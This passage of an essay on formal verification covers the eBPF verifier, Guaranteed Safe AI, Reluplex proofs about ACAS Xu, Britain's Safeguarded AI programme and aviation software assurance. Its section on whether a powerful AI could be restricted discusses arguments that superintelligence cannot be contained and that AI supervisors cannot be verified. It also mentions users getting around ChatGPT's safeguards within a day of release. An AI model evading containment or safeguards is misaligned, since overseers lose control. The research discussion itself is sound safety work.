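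The verifier creates considerable extra work for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes in popular projects such as Cilium and Katran that developers had made to get programs past the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. In 27 cases, the developers had to break up a large program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits. The developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, had to split their code into seven linked programs.

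Developers whose programs are rejected may also struggle to find out why. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the error message marks where the verifier stopped, which can be far from where the program lost the proof it needed. When a diagnostic tool pointed to the likely source, an AI model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt, up from 22.

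Some of these rejections are avoidable. The verifier may examine a branch that can never run, find an unsafe operation there and reject the whole program. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a modified version that recognises when the values on a branch are contradictory and skips that branch. The modified verifier accepted five safe test programs that the standard one rejected. It still rejected all 1,514 programs in the kernel's own test suite that it was supposed to reject.

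Another approach is to let the person loading the program supply a proof. The verifier then only has to check the proof, which usually takes far less work than finding one. *Keel* reports that two projects using this method allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected.

If the verifier wrongly accepts a program, it can let an attacker take over the machine, whereas a wrong rejection wastes a developer's time. In 2020 Linux developers fixed a bug (CVE-2020-8835) in which the verifier miscalculated the range of some 32-bit values, so it could accept programs that read and wrote kernel memory they should not have reached. Researchers have since tried to verify parts of the verifier. A proof checker in the kernel needs the same care, and *Keel* requires its checker to be free of memory errors no matter how the kernel functions it calls behave.

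The verifier's guarantee is also narrow. A program can use memory safely and finish on time but still wrongly block all of a company's network traffic. Proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI aim to let developers prove more ambitious properties of AI systems in a similar way. Developers would still have to accept that the checker might reject some very useful systems.

### Whether a powerful AI could be restricted

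Alfonseca and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds, must be able to run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether it will harm anyone would then require predicting what arbitrary programs do. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine in every case.

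They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they object that a superintelligence restricted in this way would be no use for the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. At best, they write, people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful.

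*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that undecidability still allows proofs about particular programs. More importantly, it argues, developers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do, and a capable AI presumably would too. CSER concedes that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk.

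CSER is right about the logic. The proof doesn't show that curing a disease requires being able to run every possible program. It doesn't establish the error rate either, if "error" means approving a harmful machine. A correct checker that may answer "not proved" never approves a harmful machine, and it errs only by rejecting harmless ones. But Alfonseca and colleagues have a point about what developers want to build. Many current AI agents write and run code, and users value them for that. Developers could require every program an agent writes to pass a checker like the one in Linux, but this would probably make the agent slower and less useful.

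Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that some systems are easy to verify, such as a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that the best anyone can achieve is "Safer AI". He does not think this is enough, because where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". This disagreement is more about tolerable risk than about mathematics, since only someone who accepts a very small chance of catastrophe can rely on evidence that falls short of proof.

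Two other recent papers also argue from mathematical limits. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* responds to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system. But by a theorem of the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary property holds across all possible finite systems. The paper argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs this broader guarantee, because nobody knows which system it will become.

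It then proves that, when updates can turn a safe system into an unsafe one, no general procedure can determine in advance whether a given system will still be safe after its next update. It argues that using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to understand the first AI would be just as hard to verify. A third AI would then have to check the second, and so on without end.

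The paper also shows that for any checker that tests a system on a finite set of inputs, some system behaves perfectly on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good reason not to treat test results as proof, but the result does not apply to checkers that analyse the code. For example, the Linux verifier can establish that a program terminates on every input without trying any of them.

The argument about updates also allows proofs about particular designs. Suppose the greenhouse network retrains itself every night on the day's readings, but cannot change the judge or the substitute output. The system may behave differently every day for years, but the heater will still never run at a reading of 30 degrees or more, because the proof does not depend on what the network has learned. The paper allows for this kind of protection, which it calls "shielding", but says that it reduces the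 system's capacity to improve itself. That loss is trivial for a greenhouse, but could be much greater for a system whose developers want it to redesign every part of itself, including the judge. They could instead halt the system after each change and check it again before it resumes, another option the paper describes, but the system would be out of use during the check, which might end in "not proved".

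## Guaranteed Safe AI and a verified collision-avoidance network

The greenhouse proof covers the heater's setting at a given sensor reading, but the owner cares more about the plants. To prove anything about them, she would need a description of the greenhouse itself, including how fast the heater warms the air and how wrong the sensor can be. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed adding such a description to AI systems in general, so that developers could prove things about a system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who had earlier helped prove properties of a real neural network.

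Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for a dangerous system. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers achieved this mostly with good models and generous margins, so the example supports better models of the world more than it supports formal proof.

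### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification, and produces a guarantee that other people can inspect.

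Suppose that in the greenhouse owner's world model, the sensor is wrong by at most 1 degree, the heater warms the air by at most 0.5 degrees between readings, and the air never warms while the heater is off. Her specification is that the air stays below 31.5 degrees. The heater runs only when the reading is below 30, so the true temperature is then below 31 and cannot reach 31.5 before the next reading. If the air starts below 31.5 degrees, it stays there, whatever the neural network has learned.

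But this world model leaves out the sun. On a July afternoon the air could reach 40 degrees with the heater off, and the plants would die even though the proof is correct. The guarantee applies to the real greenhouse only as far as the world model and the specification fit it.

In the formal definition, the AI is a policy $\pi$, which takes the past observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The other components are:

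- a world model $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$, which takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state;
- a safety specification $\psi$, which gives each pair of policy and world model a value $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1;
- a verifier $V_\psi$, which computes or estimates that value and may return a range.

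The system qualifies if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies within a permitted set. For example, $\psi$ could be the probability that the plants overheat this year, and the owner might permit anything up to 0.001. The system qualifies if the verifier returns a range from 0 to 0.0004, but not if it returns 0 to 0.02, even though the true probability might be zero.

The world model returns a set of distributions because people sometimes don't know the probabilities. The owner may know that the sun adds between 0 and 5 degrees an hour without knowing how likely each amount is. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe under every distribution in the set.

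Dalrymple and colleagues add two conditions. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. The greenhouse model fails the second condition because it omits the sun, but the verifier cannot detect the omission because it works only from what the model contains.

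### Weaker guarantees

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate of that limit that converges on the right value as the verifier gets more computing time. This estimate is not a guarantee in the sense of a quantified bound, because the owner doesn't know how far off it is at any given time.

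They also show how to account for possible errors in the world model. If the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Even a tiny $\epsilon$ matters over a long period. If the greenhouse takes a reading every minute and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time, the guarantee falls to about 59% over a year of 525,600 readings. The actual probability of staying safe may well be higher, since many errors in the model would be harmless, but the proof would not support a higher figure.

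Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the grades.

| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | Top grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models formally verified against the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the proof covers every possible world |
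| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

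*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Its definition is more lenient, since it admits estimates that merely converge, which belong at level 6 or 7. A buyer who hears that a system is "guaranteed safe" should therefore ask for the levels of the verifier, the world model and the safety specification, because a level 9 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

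The grades also don't measure how hard each version would be to build. The paper's examples range from translating code between programming languages, where the specification is that both programs do the same thing, to designing ways to stabilise the climate. A world model for medical diagnosis would have to describe the human body.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Some of the best-known proofs about neural networks predate the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers originally built it as a large table of situations and advice. The table needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks that could replace it and needed less than 3 megabytes.

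There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options, and the one with the lowest score becomes the new advisory. The options are "clear of conflict", meaning the drone can keep its course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

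Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total. Each node calculates a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A node is therefore either active or inactive, and once the state of every node is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

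A network with two such nodes shows why this helps. Suppose it calculates $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, and someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$. The infinitely many inputs fall into two cases: the output is $x$ when $x$ is zero or positive, and $-x$ when $x$ is negative. Neither can exceed 1, so the property holds for every input. With 300 nodes, however, there could be up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

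Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, tries to avoid examining most of the cases:

1. It writes the network as linear equations plus the ReLU rule for each node.
2. It adds the permitted inputs and the opposite of the desired property, so that any solution would be a counterexample.
3. It searches for a solution with the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems. During the search it lets nodes break the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time.
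4. If it has repaired the same node five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the node active and one with it inactive.
5. If it finds a solution, the property is false. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds for all the permitted inputs.

After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the nodes, its calculated limits often settled the rest. It solved each of eight simple test problems within 93 seconds. None of the five general-purpose solvers that Katz and colleagues compared it with solved more than three of them within four hours.

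### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues then tested ten more demanding properties. The times below are totals across the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held on 41; 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held on 1; failed on 35 | 23 |
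| 3. If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 7.8 |
| 4. If it is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 3.5 |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. If it is sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 |
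| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. If the other aircraft is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. If it is far away, after earlier advice to turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

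The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. They cover every input in a stated region, which no number of simulated flights could do.

The two properties failed for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification. Reluplex could find the conflict between network and specification, but a person who understood aircraft had to decide which was wrong.

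Property 3 shows how narrow a proved property can be. It covers only cases where the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and flying towards the drone at 960 feet per second or more, while the drone flies at 980 or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network will not call this situation clear, but it does not show that any advice could still prevent a collision.

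### What the proofs left out

Reluplex's method is defined for exact numbers, but for speed it calculates in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds them. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated rounding error and reset part of the calculation when the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are right.

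Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), searched for inputs that exploit rounding errors in image-recognition networks. They found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified the network as robust around them. A proof about idealised arithmetic may therefore not apply to the network that actually runs. Their work concerned other networks and another verifier, so it does not show that any of the ACAS Xu results is false.

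The proofs also treat each piece of advice separately. But in flight, the drone turns, its position relative to the other aircraft changes, and a network then gives new advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice prevents collisions.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran examined whether the system keeps aircraft apart. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, a drone that follows all advice immediately, and another aircraft that flies straight. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, which did not establish that the aircraft would stay apart, though a member of the public might easily have taken "formally verified" to mean that they would.

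### How large a network can be

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could verify only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, though they usually prove only that small changes to a particular image do not change its label. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that the method has potential for real networks.

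Language models are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, assuming its nodes are spread evenly over the layers. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment have over 500,000 times as many parameters, and those models are small by current standards.

Verification is difficult both because networks are large and because some properties are hard to specify precisely. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, finds that formal verification has "serious scalability challenges" and often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning. A verifier can check whether changing each pixel of an image slightly would change its label, but it cannot check whether a network recognises every pedestrian, because that property has no precise specification.

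### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, began the largest public attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, led by David Dalrymple, had £59 million over about four years. Bengio joined as scientific director, the German magazine t3n reported in *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check whether other AI systems were safe to use in critical areas such as transport and energy. t3n noted that such gatekeepers were hypothetical and that formal verification then worked only for fairly small systems.

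ARIA also funded nine teams to work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One planned to calculate guarantees for AI that manages business processes. The other, SAGEflex, was to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across Britain's power grid. According to the university, grid operators had not adopted the type of AI used in SAGEflex because it lacked safety guarantees.

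The programme changed direction in late 2025. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) had invited teams to apply to run a project on the AI component from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency cancelled the selection because leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team.

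In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA also shifted its attention from the gatekeeper to making society more resilient, because timely international agreement on requiring gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann had by then succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

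The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, showed that formal verification could make software meaningfully more secure. ARIA hopes AI can make verification faster and cheaper.

A firewall is much easier to describe mathematically than a power grid with people's cars and heat pumps connected to it, because a firewall handles packets of data under known rules. ARIA said it made the change because AI was progressing quickly and information technology gives quicker feedback. It did not cite any failure to model the physical world. Even so, the programme has moved its first test to an area where critics of Guaranteed Safe AI would expect formal proof to work best.

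The plan still includes physical systems. For a neural network that controls a power grid, Ammann suggests that AI could search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the grid stays stable. A classic example is an energy-like function that always decreases until the system settles. Checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding one, as with the proofs supplied to the Linux kernel.

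By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools and had some left to allocate for applications. Ammann describes the work on tools as "long-horizon technical bets" and presents most of the benefits as conditional on their success. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and so far it is stronger evidence of what researchers think is worth attempting than of what they can guarantee.

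### The dispute over the physical world

Critics accept that people can prove properties of software. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that such proofs start from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology rarely provide. Even with complete rules, he argued, collecting accurate enough data about the initial conditions would be very difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose standard for assurance is a justified limit on failures, regard the proposals as speculative.

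Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree about initial conditions. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. But they argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.

This reply works less well when the environment includes people. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) described a forerunner of the three-part design, with a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. They wrote that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables. Engineers often handle an unknown environment by letting the model include more behaviour than could really occur, but Seshia and colleagues warned that in traffic this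 would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless.

If the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, no car can be proved safe driving past a bus stop at normal speed. If it assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the proof is easy but does not cover a child who runs after a ball. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. They concede that a model of people that was both accurate and interpretable would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Choosing a set that covers what people actually do, but is narrow enough that a useful system can still be proved safe, seems to me the hardest problem for their proposal.

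Seshia and colleagues suggested two ways to make the task easier. Engineers could specify how the whole car should behave, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, without defining what its vision system should recognise. They could also identify the assumptions behind a proof and have the car check that they hold as it drives. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring, with a trustworthy backup system. But by the time a monitor detects that a child has broken the model's assumptions, there may be no safe action left.

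A property as broad as "cause no harm" is also difficult to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Somebody has to choose the default. For example, a medical AI might recommend a drug that leaves a cancer patient alive but permanently tired, when a gentler drug would have worked as well. The AI has caused harm if the default is good health, but not if the default is untreated cancer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

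Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. This is a good reason to write world models, even for systems that nobody can fully verify. But explicit assumptions can still be false, so the reply supports a more modest claim than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

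"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI's own model might be accurate but impossible for people to interpret, and an AI can cause serious harm by accident without modelling the world well.

Formal verification has traditionally required scarce specialists, even for fairly simple software. The reply that has gained the most force since 2024 is that AI could take over much of the work of writing proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues expected this, and pointed out that people would need to trust only a proof checker of a few hundred lines, not the AI. Ammann's plan relies on the same division of labour. As evidence of how quickly AI programming has improved, she cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line biology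 toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

Making proofs easier to produce would help with large systems, but it would not settle whether the world model is accurate or the specification is right. Ammann recognises this, writing that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully. An AI might prove overnight that the greenhouse never reaches 31.5 degrees, and a small checker might confirm every line, but someone would still have to notice that the model leaves out sunlight.

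## Flight software and its design assurance levels

Regulators want any system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This target also matters for the software that now helps to control most airliners, but nobody can test a program for long enough to show that it meets the target. Aviation authorities therefore accept a set of engineering practices instead, which become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse.

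### Where one in a billion comes from

The target for each failure condition is a share of the target for all aircraft systems. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

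The same target is also stated in words. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which gives roughly the same rate.

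Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of experiencing a failure that occurs at the target rate. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so with a much looser target, the manufacturer would expect crashes.

### Three billion hours without a failure

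A program gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs in the same state, but its failures in flight can still be treated as random because nobody knows when wind, speed and pilot commands will combine to trigger a hidden mistake. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) models this by giving each input a small probability $p$ of causing a failure. If the program handles $K$ inputs an hour, the chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $(1-p)^{Kt}$, which is very close to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda = Kp$ is the failure rate per hour.

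Suppose testers run a program for $t$ hours and see no failure. If its true rate were $\lambda$, they would have had a chance of $e^{-\lambda t}$ of seeing such a clean run. To claim with confidence $C$ that the rate is below $\lambda$, they need this chance to be no more than $1-C$. The shortest sufficient test is therefore

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}.$$

For 95% confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3.0. With $\lambda = 10^{-9}$, the test takes three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. If the program failed once during the test, engineers would correct it and then have a new program to test.

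Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe. A tester who knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure should give the program a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of surviving another $t$ hours. Setting $t = t_0$ gives the even odds in Bloomfield and Rushby's testing argument. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another billion hours is about one in a million.

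Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to measure how a program's reliability improves as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet Butler and Finelli's target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

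The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and put the versions' outputs to a vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and an engineer who assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of 1,000.

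Cheap computing has since made it possible to simulate much more flying. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this allows longer tests. The limit then comes from other doubts, such as whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the software that checks the test results can detect a wrong one.

### From the effect of a failure to a level

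The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed DO-178C, which gives airlines' suppliers a way to get software approved without measuring its failure rate. Before applying it, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or acted when it shouldn't, and place the worst effect in one of five classes. The class determines the software's level.

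| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives (number needing independence) | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 (30) | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 (18) | Every outcome of every decision |
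| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 (5) | Every statement |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | $10^{-3}$ | D | 26 (2) | No set amount |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 | No set amount |

The objectives cover all of development. At level A, engineers write requirements for what the software should do, refine them into detailed requirements, and trace each piece of code back to the requirement it implements. Reviewers check that each stage agrees with the one before. At level D, developers must still test the program against its main requirements, but nobody has to review the source code. For objectives that need independence, someone other than the author must check the work, because a programmer who misunderstood a requirement will probably misunderstand it again during review.

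An example shows how the coverage rules differ. Suppose the wing spoilers, panels that reduce lift after landing, should open only if the wheels are carrying weight and spinning, but a programmer mistakenly writes "or" instead of "and". Level C requires only that a test run the statement that opens the spoilers. A test with both conditions true does this, and the result looks right. Level B also requires a test in which the spoilers stay shut. If the tester makes both conditions false, the result still looks right. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The tester therefore has to try spinning wheels with no weight on them, and the spoilers open when they should not.

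Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and then measure which code the tests reached. Unreached code may mean a test is missing or the code serves no requirement. Coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement. If the designers forgot that wheels can slide without spinning on a wet runway, the software could pass every level A test and still leave the spoilers shut.

### Why a level is not a failure rate

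The $10^{-9}$ beside level A in the table is the maximum hourly rate for the failure condition, not for software failures. Engineers calculate this rate from the rates at which hardware wears out and breaks, and they include no figure for programming mistakes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Safety integrity levels, the equivalent classes in general industry, do come with target failure rates.

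Following the practices well gives people reason to believe that a program contains no mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for the "probability of perfection". An engineer may be 99% sure that a program is perfect, but if it does contain a mistake, its design assurance level doesn't show whether it might fail once in a million years or on its next flight.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in their 1993 paper that regulators require a very low failure probability but, because nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They later acknowledged that some people considered this a caricature. Defenders of the standard have used the same mathematics to argue that regulators are right not to demand a demonstration that nobody can give.

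That defence explains why regulators do not ask for the number, but it does not show that the practices achieve it. Another response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's designers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed more protection had to add a separate safety system.

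### What the safety record can show

Airliners are extremely safe, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this record justifies the way authorities certify them. They also explain how the method might work without an impossible test. Suppose good engineering has made people 95% confident that a system has no faults. By a conservative statistical argument, $n$ hours without a failure then give grounds to expect another $10n$, not just another $n$. A manufacturer could test for 10,000 hours without a failure and have grounds to expect 100,000 safe hours, enough for 30 aircraft in their first year. That year's experience would support a longer period with more aircraft, and so on.

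This argument depends on the initial confidence, on future flights resembling past ones, and on airlines reporting faults and manufacturers correcting them, as aviation authorities require. The first passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, although Bloomfield and Rushby think the risk is acceptable at each stage.

The record is weaker evidence that software meets the billion-hour target. If an aircraft type had flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the formula above would give, at 95% confidence, an upper bound of about three failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target rate. Pooling hours across aircraft types gives a larger total, but the types run different programs, and a new aircraft's software may resemble none of them.

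A method's past successes give only limited assurance about the next system built with it. For someone who knows only that a method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability that the next one succeeds at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 successes, the next system still has a one-in-22 chance of missing its target. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the earlier systems are known to have met their targets.

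The record also does not show how much of aircraft safety is due to DO-178C rather than to other safeguards. Pilots correct malfunctions, back-up systems take over, and authorities ground aircraft when they find a serious fault. Nobody flies level A and level D versions of the same flight controls to compare their accident rates. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much recommended software practices improve the chance of success, and they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often supposedly proved properties turned out to be false. The record is therefore good evidence for the whole system of certification and operation, but much weaker evidence of what the extra objectives at level A achieve.

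### MCAS and the wrong class

All of this assumes that engineers put the function in the right class to begin with. On the Boeing 737 MAX, they did not.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affect how it handles when its nose is high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down in ordinary flight, and again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

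Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, pull against it, and promptly use the trim switches to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that, if necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the motor that moved the tail. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

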